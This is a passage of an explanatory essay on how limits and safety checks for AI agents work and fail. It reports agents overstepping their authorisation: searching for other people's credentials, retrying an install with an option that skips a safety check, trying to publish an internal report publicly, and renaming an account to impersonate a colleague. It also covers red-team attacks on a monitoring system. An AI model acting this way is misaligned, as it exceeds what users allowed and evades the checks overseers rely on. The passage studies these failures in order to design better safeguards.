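Changing the underlying model creates more work. Pan and colleagues found that developers fit their prompts and tests to the behaviour of a particular model, so a newer model can break an agent that worked before. One team kept old models running alongside new ones for this reason. In the survey, people wrote 79 percent of the prompts by hand, sometimes with a model's help. Most prompts were under 500 tokens, but some exceeded 10,000. The longest were usually for customer-facing agents that need many safeguards, so the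 agents with the most rules also have the most to recheck when the model changes.

Correcting the rules can introduce new errors, as MYCIN's builders found. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's auto mode with synthetic examples of dangerous behaviour, and Anthropic changed the system in response. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had not seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old version had caught. The change was an improvement overall, though it could leave a customer who depended on the lost protection worse off.

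### Agents that meet a restriction and carry on

A limit is less useful if an agent tries to get around it. Anthropic's internal records include several examples. One agent met a login error and began searching the computer for credentials belonging to other people or systems. Another tried to install software on a live system, failed a safety check, and tried again with an option that skips the check. A third could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

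Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour. The agent tries to do what the user wants but goes further than the user authorised. Such actions are hard to detect because they look like reasonable problem-solving and involve no hostile reasoning.

These cases suggest that a limit should cover the harm it is meant to prevent, as well as the most obvious way of causing it. A broken upload link stopped the third agent from using one drive, but a rule that the report must stay inside the company would also have covered the public website. As with the tetracycline rule, whoever applies the limit needs to know what it protects.

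An early limit can also prevent a long series of later errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. A list of permitted actions that left out changes to user accounts would have stopped it at the first mistake.

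Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs, mostly on benchmark tasks. In the typical run, the first error came 18 percent of the way through, but its effect became visible much later. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents seldom acted on it. A supervisor who checked only the final result would have found the error too late to save most of the work. The researchers conclude that task limits fixed at the start, independent judges, and checks of the agent's beliefs against its surroundings would have addressed most of the failures. However, the labels came from a language model, and nobody reran the tasks with those controls in place.

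### What incident reports and company figures leave out

Incident reports include only what somebody noticed, and nobody has a reason to report an agent that meets a restriction and stops. A list of workarounds therefore shows that agents sometimes ignore limits, but not how often. It also doesn't show what a person would have done in the same position, and people look for ways around inconvenient restrictions too.

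Anthropic's comparison of real sessions has a similar gap. Among sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the monitoring flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto-mode sessions. Such actions would then occur in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto-mode sessions, which would reverse the ranking.

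The sessions came only from users who had agreed to share their data, and a language model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. An outside evaluator could resolve much of this uncertainty by grading a random sample of all sessions, including those the monitoring never flagged.
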